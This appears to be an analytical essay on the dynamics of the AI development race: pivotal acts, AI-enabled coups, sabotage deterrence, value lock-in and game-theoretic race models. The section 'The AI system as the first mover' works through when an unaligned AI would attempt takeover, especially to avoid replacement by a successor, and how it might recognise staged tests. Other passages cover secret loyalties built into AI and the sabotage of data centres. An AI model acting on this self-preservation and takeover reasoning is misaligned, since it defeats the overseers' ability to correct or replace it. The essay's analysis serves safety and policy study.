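A leader can usually put off acting for a month, but it can't undo the action once it has acted. Waiting is therefore valuable whenever the leader might learn something important, such as whether its AI will do what its makers intended or whether its rival has a hidden way to retaliate. Acting might kill many people, and a failed attempt would turn allies into enemies. A benevolent leader should give more weight to harm to foreigners than a selfish one would, so it should demand better odds of success before acting.

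Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and governments may regard it as science fiction. Leaders who do are unlikely to start a war over it, though that might change if they saw clear evidence that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

Pressure could also change attitudes to risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Germany had already surrendered when the test took place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

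### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers could each take a drastic, irreversible step that would do harm. Each studies the question honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the step is good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them acts.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference.

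The curse favours error because the actor with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. Suppose an act would do 100 units of harm, and each actor's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 100. The average estimate will be about −100, which is correct, but the most favourable of five estimates will average about +16. Even if all five actors are equally intelligent and want the same thing, the one that acts will usually be the one whose error was largest in the favourable direction. In a race, the developer that acts will tend to be the one that most overrates its own system's safety or the danger of letting a rival win.

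An actor can correct for this by asking why the others have held back and treating their restraint as evidence. The group can also decide together. If three of the five developers had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of a mistaken act would fall from 41% to just under 1%. Racing developers would struggle to do either, because they keep their evidence secret and each may attribute a rival's restraint to weakness instead of good judgement.

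The 41% figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. Developers that read the same research and hire from the same universities may make the same mistakes. If all five always erred together, the chance of a mistaken act would be only 10%, and a majority vote wouldn't reduce it.

### A pivotal act by a careful developer

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act also begins with the number of possible actors. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a careful developer can't make the world safe just by declining to build a dangerous system, because knowledge and hardware spread and several others will be able to build one within a couple of years. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of building a system that killed everyone, the chance that at least one did so would be 88%. Yudkowsky concludes that the first developer able to align a powerful system must use that system,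 while competitors are few, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroying the specialised chips that train AI. He doesn't recommend this particular act, but offers it as a rough measure of how large the intervention would have to be. He also thinks a system too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to do the job. The developer would therefore have to rely on a system whose failure could be catastrophic, and get it right the first time.

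The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a company's plan to disable other people's computers by force does damage long before anyone carries it out. The plan makes the company a threat to every other company and government, so they have less reason to share safety research with it and more reason to reach powerful AI first. Staff who dislike the plan may leave or stop trusting their managers. Critch would prefer developers to produce evidence and tools that help governments and other institutions control dangerous AI, so that no single company has to impose that control.

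Fearon's model helps explain why good intentions would not answer Critch's objection. A developer that announces a pivotal act is announcing a large, rapid shift in power, which gives rivals a reason to attack first. If the developer kept the plan secret, rivals who suspected one existed would have no way to learn how limited it was.

Critch's alternative depends on governments acting in time. If they could not, Yudkowsky's argument would regain much of its force. But the unilateralist's curse would distort a developer's judgement that governments had failed. Among several developers, the first to give up on collective action would probably be the one that most underestimated its chances of success.

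### The AI system as the first mover

The first actor to try to take control might be an AI system that its makers had failed to align. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that such a system would have to consider what it stood to gain, how likely it was to succeed, and how good its alternative was.

Suppose a system values complete control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. If it expects cooperation to lead to a future it values at 20, it should not try to take control until its chance of success exceeds 20%. Now suppose its makers plan to replace it in three months with a more capable successor that will probably have different goals. Cooperation might then be worth only 2, so an attempt with a 5% chance of success would look worthwhile. The system can't wait for better odds, as a government with a growing lead could, because it is about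 to lose its position.

This could both help and harm human safety. Early attempts at poor odds would mostly fail, warning people while they could still respond. But across twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. A system that expected its successor to share its goals, or cared only about its current task, would have much less reason to try.

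Testing for this is difficult because, as Carlsmith pointed out, developers can't give a system a real chance to take over the world and then correct it if it does. They can stage a false opportunity, but a system much more capable than its testers might recognise the test. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that systems can disregard their instructions, but breaking rules to score well on a task is very different from trying to take permanent control.

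Rendall and colleagues also describe a version of Schelling's problem between people and machines. People who fear that an AI is about to escape their control have a reason to shut it down, and an AI that expects this has a reason to move first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Developers could make cooperation more attractive by promising to preserve old systems or to give them something they value. But the AI may be hard to convince if the people making the promise have spent months testing it with staged situations.

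### Small groups inside the leading project

A country that wins the race can still lose control of its advantage to a few of its own citizens. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to help them or at least stand aside, and soldiers, police and officials can refuse. Advanced AI could replace many of these people. The paper describes three routes to a coup. A leader might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally, someone might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, or a small group might keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack and military planning, to itself.

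AI also changes the incentives of anyone tempted to try. Suppose a plot needs fifty people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is only 36%. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people need to know, that chance rises to 94%. The plotters also have fewer supporters to reward afterwards. Someone with no wish to rule may also act pre-emptively because he believes that a colleague or the president is about to act.

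The paper's argument is theoretical, since nobody has yet used advanced AI to seize a state. The need for human help was also never a complete safeguard. Some past coups succeeded with modest forces because most of the army waited to see who would win. But racing would make the danger worse, because a government that wants to beat its rival has reasons to gather its best AI in one secret project, under a short chain of command, with few outsiders able to inspect it.

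Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let independent experts search them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to powerful capabilities so that none has a monopoly. These measures take time and reduce secrecy, so developers who think they are barely ahead will be tempted to put them off.

### Stopping the leader by sabotage

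Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would prevent any state from winning outright. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. If a state tries to use AI to dominate the others, they will expect it either to succeed or to lose control of the AI, with disastrous results for them too. They will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that foresees this won't start one.

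A rival would begin with espionage. It might then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or blackmailed employees to corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, then bomb the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader could protect itself by moving its data centres underground. An underground site could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre, its total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

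They don't expect the standoff to last on its own. They want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, keep large data centres unfortified and far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

Deterrence of this kind depends on seeing what a rival is doing. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that if a military build-up is fully visible and takes years, stronger rivals can threaten to strike before it is complete, so nobody begins it. AI fits this argument only in part. Satellites can reveal a large data centre, but, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, they don't show which algorithms are running inside. A self-improving system might become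 dangerous in a few months without any new buildings.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as a precedent, wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. If an attack sets a leader with a one-year lead back by three months, the leader is still nine months ahead and now knows where its defences are weak. Saboteurs would have to succeed repeatedly to keep a leader from finishing.

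Rendall and colleagues question whether states would carry out the more violent threats, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

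MAIM has its own unilateralist's curse. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect to lose its project if *any* rival considers the risk unacceptable. If five rivals each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for domination, the project would face a 41% chance of attack. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also recognised this version of the curse, in which any one member of a group can spoil something that most of them rightly support.

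If sabotage works, it weakens first-mover advantage but doesn't favor benevolent actors, since a rival can disable a democratic project as easily as a dictatorial one. It does little about races between companies in the same country, where neither side can threaten air strikes. If sabotage is expected but unreliable, it could make things worse by giving a leader that expects an attack next month another reason to use its system this month.

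### What would make the outcome permanent

Governments that seized power have lost it because soldiers changed sides, a ruler died and his successors wanted something else, or a foreign power defeated them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove all these causes.

Loyal AI systems could do the work of police, soldiers and officials. They would not strike for higher pay or refuse to fire on a crowd unless someone had designed them to refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. To rely on such systems, the rulers would need to have solved the alignment problem, at least for their own purposes. Otherwise, the systems could keep the rulers from power as well.

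Preserving a regime's goals would be easier with machines than with people. A ruler's heirs may not share his beliefs, whereas a computer can store a set of goals exactly and compare copies to correct errors. Suppose a regime keeps three copies, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of damage at any given point in the text. If the regime repairs each damaged copy from the other two, the chance that at least two are damaged at the same point in the same year is about 0.03%, and more copies would reduce it further. Even an exact text can be ambiguous in situations its writers never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a regime might settle such cases by preserving detailed models of its founders' minds and consulting them.

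Like the singleton Bostrom described, the regime would also need to have no outside rival. It would still have to prepare for natural disasters and for any part of itself that tried to break away. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution with overwhelming power and well-aligned AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This conclusion is about what would be feasible under those conditions, not how likely anyone is to meet them, and nobody can test an institution over such a period.

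None of these mechanisms requires good values, and a benevolent winner would have reasons to be wary of them. People who had permanently fixed their moral views in 1700 would have preserved slavery, and a modern winner may be making equally serious mistakes. It could avoid making them permanent by leaving the future open, but then someone less scrupulous might seize control. It might instead lock in only a narrow rule, such as a ban on anyone taking absolute power, and leave everything else to later generations. Enforcing even that rule for ever would take AI systems that nobody could overrule, and the winner would have to design them correctly just after finishing a race.

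## Race models in which caution costs speed

A developer that spends six months testing its system finishes six months later. Game theorists have modelled this trade-off between caution and speed to find out how much safety competitors give up and which of them wins. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

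### The Armstrong model

Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Suppose one team has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.6, while its rival has capability 0.7 and chooses safety 0.3. The scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less capable team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

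A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by giving up a little safety. If μ is 10, even giving up all safety seldom makes up for being less able.

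Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. If nobody knows even their own capability, all n teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains esε/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk, which costs it ε/n on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

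s = μ/(en)

or 1 if that is smaller. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5.

If each team knows only its own capability x, a stronger team can afford more safety. With two teams, lowering safety by ε now raises the chance of winning by ε/[(1 − s′)μ], where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The team would have won anyway with probability x/μ. Setting gain equal to cost gives es/(1 − s′) = x, and the solution is s = x/(1 + e). For n teams it is

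s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. When e is 1, each of two teams chooses a safety level of half its capability. If μ is also 1, the more capable team has a capability of two-thirds on average, so the winner's average safety is one-third.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to choose a safety level that the follower won't try to undercut. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake it by going just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

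s = Δ/e

so the leader chooses exactly that, or 1 if it can. These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak.

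None of these percentages is a forecast. A μ of 1 means that abandoning all safety is worth as much as the difference between the best and worst possible teams, and nobody has measured μ for AI. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model in which a disaster ends both firms' profits, firms can speed up or pause at any time.

### Why information can raise the risk

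A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it needs to cut corners. Once it learns that it is weak, it has less to lose by taking risks, since it would seldom have won anyway. In this model, even strong teams never become more careful when they learn their strength. They give up more of their capability for safety than weak teams do, which brings the scores closer together and makes a small cut in safety more likely to change the winner. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, a team that doesn't know its capability chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team that does know chooses a level equal to half its capability, so only the strongest possible team is as careful as before.

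Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is far ahead and chooses 0.7. But if the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.88, making them public lowers the leader's safety level from 0.45 to 0.02, and the race is almost certain to end in disaster.

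When capability matters a lot, as in the last row of the table, close races cause most of the danger. If capabilities are private, the winner can be dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. Close races are much more common, because two teams of any strength can be closely matched. Letting a rival's inspectors into a leading AI company could therefore backfire by revealing that the rival has almost caught up, as well as by revealing a frighteningly large lead. Making capabilities public can be safer when enmity is lower, as the third row shows.

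### What a benevolent leader can do with its lead

The most capable team wins in all three of these equilibria. Cutting corners makes its victory more dangerous but doesn't change who wins. In their model, Armstrong and colleagues assign capability at random, regardless of the teams' aims, so a benevolent team is exactly as likely to win as any other.

In the model, a hostile follower can remove most of the benefit of a good leader without winning the race. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the follower's enmity. The leader's own enmity doesn't matter. Suppose a leader that would be equally happy for anyone to succeed is 0.2 ahead of a follower with an enmity of 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. The follower has abandoned safety completely, so if the leader were any more careful, it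 would lose to a project that was certain to end in disaster. Halving the follower's enmity would cut the risk to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that could publicly bind itself to full safety and accept defeat. The hostile follower could then win with a safety level just below 0.8, so the risk of disaster would be about 20%. The leader would prefer this to winning at 80% risk unless its enmity were above 0.75. A leader that cared only about avoiding disaster should want to lose, if it trusted the follower to take no more risk than it needed to win.

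A leader could also try to make its victory less unwelcome. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to give a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes. This multiplies the firms' effective enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

where d is how bad they think it is for the money to go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. If they promise half and d is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. The risk for a leader 0.2 ahead falls from 80% to 68%. But the promise works only if rivals believe it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. Fearon's rising states had the same difficulty in promising to share their gains.

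### A careful team against a careless one

Some teams may insist on a certain level of safety whatever their rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include this case, but its scoring rule is enough to calculate it. Suppose one of two teams fixes its safety level g higher than the other's. It wins only if its capability is more than g higher too, which happens with probability

(μ − g)²/(2μ²)

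In a two-team race where the range of abilities (μ) is 1 and the handicap from caution (g) is 0.3, the careful team wins 24.5% of the time. If μ is 3, it wins 40.5% of the time, because the same handicap matters less when abilities vary more. The handicap matters more when there are more teams. If μ is 1 and one careful team faces four careless ones, it wins about 3% of the time, compared with 20% if all five had equal chances.

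Whether caution is still worth it depends on the team's enmity towards its rival. Suppose μ is 1, the careless team's safety is 0.5, and the other team can match that or choose 0.8. Choosing 0.8 raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 50% to 57%, since the careful team sometimes wins, but it lowers that team's own chance of winning safely from 25% to about 20%. The team should choose caution only if its enmity is below about 0.58. A well-meaning team that distrusts its rival could easily have more enmity than that.

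The handicap depends only on caution, so a dictatorship that tested everything would suffer it too.

Several things could reduce or reverse the handicap. Careful work may improve the product, for example by finding faults early, when they are quicker to fix. If safety work saved two-thirds of the time it took, a g of 0.3 would act like a g of 0.1, and the careful team's chance of winning would rise from 24.5% to 40.5%. If it saved more time than it took, the careful team would be the favourite. Good researchers might also prefer to work for a careful employer, and a 0.3 advantage in average capability would restore even odds. Or the careless team might have an accident that ruined only its own project. If the chance of such an accident before the finish were 50%, the careful team would win about 62% of the time.

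### How unsafe methods spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which accidents hurt only the player that causes them. Players race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better, rather than working out an equilibrium, so successful methods spread through the population. An unsafe player works v times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything. Two players who finish together split the prize.

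When the prize is large and close, it matters much more than anything a player earns along the way. Suppose unsafe players work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (v = 1.5) but have a 60% chance of a setback (p = 0.6). Payoffs are per round of work, scaled so that a safe player who took the whole prize alone would get 1. Two safe players get 0.5 each. Two unsafe players would get 0.75 each because they finish sooner, but the risk of a setback reduces this to 0.3. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 0.6, and the safe one gets nothing. Being unsafe gives a higher payoff against either kind of opponent, so the whole population ends up unsafe, even though everyone would be better off if everyone were safe.

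Safety is better for all, yet unsafe play spreads, when

1 − 1/v < p < 1 − 1/(3v)

For a v of 1.5, that means a risk between 33% and 78%. Above this range, setbacks are so common that players copy those who develop safely. Below it, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for the players as a group, because the extra speed is worth the occasional setback. Rules that slowed everyone down would then make the players worse off. This result is based only on the players' own payoffs, so a 30% risk that is a good gamble for two companies might still be terrible for the people living near their laboratories.

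Starting out safe and then copying the opponent's last move doesn't help here, because nothing a player does later can make up for losing the prize. The strategy does well in many repeated games because it can punish bad behaviour later. Safe play does better when the prize is very distant. In one version, a prize of 10,000 takes a million rounds to win, so it is worth 0.01 a round, while ordinary products earn 4 a round. Safe play then usually spreads, sometimes even where the group would gain from taking more risks.

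Adding competitors widens the range of conditions in which unsafe play spreads against the group's interest, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone who ignores safety and wins. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found much less unsafe play in networks where a few players competed with a great many others than when everyone competed with everyone. Arranging the players in a regular grid made almost no difference. The simulated populations had at least 100 players, so it is unclear how well these findings apply to the few companies leading AI development.

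The outcome also depends heavily on what happens after an accident. In Han and colleagues' model, a safe player gets none of the prize even when its unsafe opponent has an accident. If the safe player could carry on and collect the prize, it would average 0.6 against an unsafe opponent in the example above, instead of nothing, and caution would be much harder to displace. This assumption seems more realistic for a failed product launch than for an accident that led governments to ban the technology.

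### Luck, and accidents by the loser

The higher score always wins in Armstrong's model, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If the states score k₁ and k₂, the state with k₁ wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

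Careful states do better when luck plays a larger role, which happens when m is low. If two equally capable states differ in safety by 0.3, the more careful one wins 43% of the time when m is 1, but only 5% when m is 10. Luck also makes cutting corners less rewarding, so both states choose more safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the role of luck also affects whether making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of showing weak states that they are far behind outweighs the danger of revealing a close race.

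One race model predicts that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily to finish the bomb. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain the urgency equally well.

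Their account of the 1950s missile race has a similar weakness, because the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how much safety it gave up to build them. Soviet boasts helped persuade the US Air Force that it was far behind, so the United States hurried, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The race is still a good example of a country speeding up because it wrongly thought it was losing.

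The loser's work can also cause a disaster if both states run dangerous tests before either finishes, so a careful winner would not be enough to make the race safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each state then cuts its own safety further, because it gets less of the benefit of being careful. In the two-team case with no information and with e and μ both equal to 1, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's.

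They also model races in which democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, an assumption based on evidence that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. In this model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it can't fully act on its concern about disasters while its rival cuts corners.

### When a follower gambles

In Armstrong's model, the follower never gets to use its technology, so a larger lead always makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft. They model two states that learn over time and can each decide when to stop learning and act. A state can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits long enough will master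 the technology and can then use it without risk.

A follower will usually wait if it is far behind, because its crude technology would probably fail, or if it doesn't much mind losing. The danger comes from a hostile follower that has a fair chance of winning with the technology it already has. It expects to lose if it waits, so it gambles. Catching up would reduce the risk, because the follower could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may also act sooner than it would like, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that experimental subjects showed a similar tendency to take more risks when they were behind.

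A moderate lead over a hostile rival can therefore be more dangerous than no lead. A well-intentioned country that tries to get ahead so that it can be careful may need to get so far ahead that its rival gives up, and the race may be at its most dangerous on the way there. Stafford and colleagues point out that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or the leader pull further away, but they think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

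Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can raise the risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from using their most powerful technology if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, only the leader uses it. Below 17%, both use it at once. Research that lowered the chance from 22% to 15% would therefore make each use safer but the race as a whole more dangerous, because both states would stop holding back. Further safety improvements would then reduce the overall risk, since neither state would be holding back anymore. These results are for the safest equilibrium available in each case, so they don't depend on the states failing to coordinate.

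Sharing technology might persuade the follower to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution* by Stafford and Trager (2022), the leader gives the follower other useful discoveries, and in return the follower agrees not to develop the dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. That is probably because a follower close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far in front has little reason to share.

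## Race models in which every racer shares the danger

If an accident at any one developer can ruin them all, each bears only part of the danger it adds. Suppose there are three AI labs, each worth $100 billion to its owners. One can speed up in a way that earns it an extra $2 billion but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that wipes out all three. Its own expected loss is $1 billion, so it speeds up. The three labs' combined expected loss is $3 billion, so as a group they would have done better if it had held back. If $1.5 billion of its gain came from customers it took from the other two, the group gained only $0.5 billion. These figures leave out the harm to anyone outside the industry.

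### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models both effects over a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the danger at every later stage. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, although it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab also wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

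When each lab acts in its own interest, all three spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A single share for all three, chosen only to maximise their combined value, would be 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months, with a risk of about 6%. Such a small share is enough because the labs' computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with.

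Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger another month of delay must remove before a racing lab will accept it. The answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end, and κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of the prize. With three labs, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the answer is 8.3% a month. Under the common rule it is r alone, or 0.25%, because the labs all finish together and speed wins nobody the prize.

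If the labs drew lots for the prize, κ would be zero, the hurdle would fall to 0.75% and the risk would fall to 12%. Ending the contest this way would close 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the labs already had to count all the danger they add, ending the contest would close only 39% of that gap. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add make each other stronger, so no single percentage measures how much of the danger comes from the contest.

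### What one lab can do alone

Suppose one lab adopts the 0.06% share by itself. The other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of the remaining danger comes from the two labs that are still racing. The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning drops from 33% to about 1%. A milder cut, to 10%, would leave it a 19% chance but lower the risk only to 68%. In this model, a benevolent lab that makes the race even somewhat safer gives up much of its chance of winning.

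Compulsory safety work has a limited effect on its own, because the labs respond by speeding up. If each had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If a common rule also limited their speed, the risk would fall to 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

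More labs make the race faster. Two labs would each spend 11% on capability research and run a 53% risk, while four would each spend 95% and run an 81% risk. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller part of the danger it adds. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which Gan cites, has a related finding that splitting an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. In Gan's model, each lab instead brings its own computers. If each also brings its own full share of danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan tried, from one lab to five. Rivalry between companies in the leading country, which may help followers abroad keep up, could therefore also make the race more dangerous.

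Complete openness would slow the labs down. If they all published their capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. All three would also be advancing one shared frontier, so extra work by one lab would bring its own finish forward by only a third as much as before, while still adding the same third of the danger. Its trade-off between time and danger would then match the common rule's exactly. In practice, openness would be incomplete because labs would delay some findings and keep others private. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also read the published findings.

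### How much depends on the inputs

The 75% risk is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share and then chose the κ that would make labs pick it. The model therefore can't show that labs would race this hard, only that if they do, a one-year head start must multiply a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. Nobody has measured whether it does. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 4%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, compared with 65% in the main case.

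No value of κ produces a 50% race if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months or if the full-speed risk is below about 12%. At such low risks, impatience and uncounted danger are enough to push the labs past 50% without any contest. Gan notes that the median risk in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10%, below that limit, though the researchers weren't estimating the risk of an 18-month race. The fit also fails if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems rather than from building stronger ones, or if a one-year pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49%. The labs can still race when the fit fails. With κ at its usual value and a 12-month takeoff, they spend 95% on capability research.

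The case for going slowly depends most on safety research. In the main scenario, a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If the research achieved nothing, delay would only expose the labs to the danger for longer, and even a rule common to all the labs wouldn't slow them down.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The labs in Gan's model choose their pace once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any time. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

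If the danger above the threshold is constant, what the firms do depends on where it lies relative to two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and the threshold rises half as fast as the firms can move. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. If the danger is below 5%, racing together adds more to profits than the risk takes away, so both firms prefer to race, and they do. Between 5% and 10%, both would rather keep to the threshold. Doing so is an equilibrium, but so is racing, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground. Above 10%, even a leader whose rival never slows would rather wait at the threshold for a while than press on. Keeping to the threshold is still an equilibrium, but permanent racing by both firms no longer is.

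Moderate danger can therefore be worse for the public than severe danger. A 4% annual risk is low enough for the firms to race willingly, yet over ten years it adds up to a 33% chance of disaster. The firms in this model care only about their profits. Firms that also cared about other people's losses would hold back at lower levels of danger.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If the threshold rose at 80% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs in the example would drop to 2% and 4%. A leader that shows restraint still loses its lead, because in the cooperative equilibrium it waits for its rival to catch up, and then they advance together. A leader that is already too far above the threshold won't wait, because it would lose too much growth while remaining exposed to disaster.

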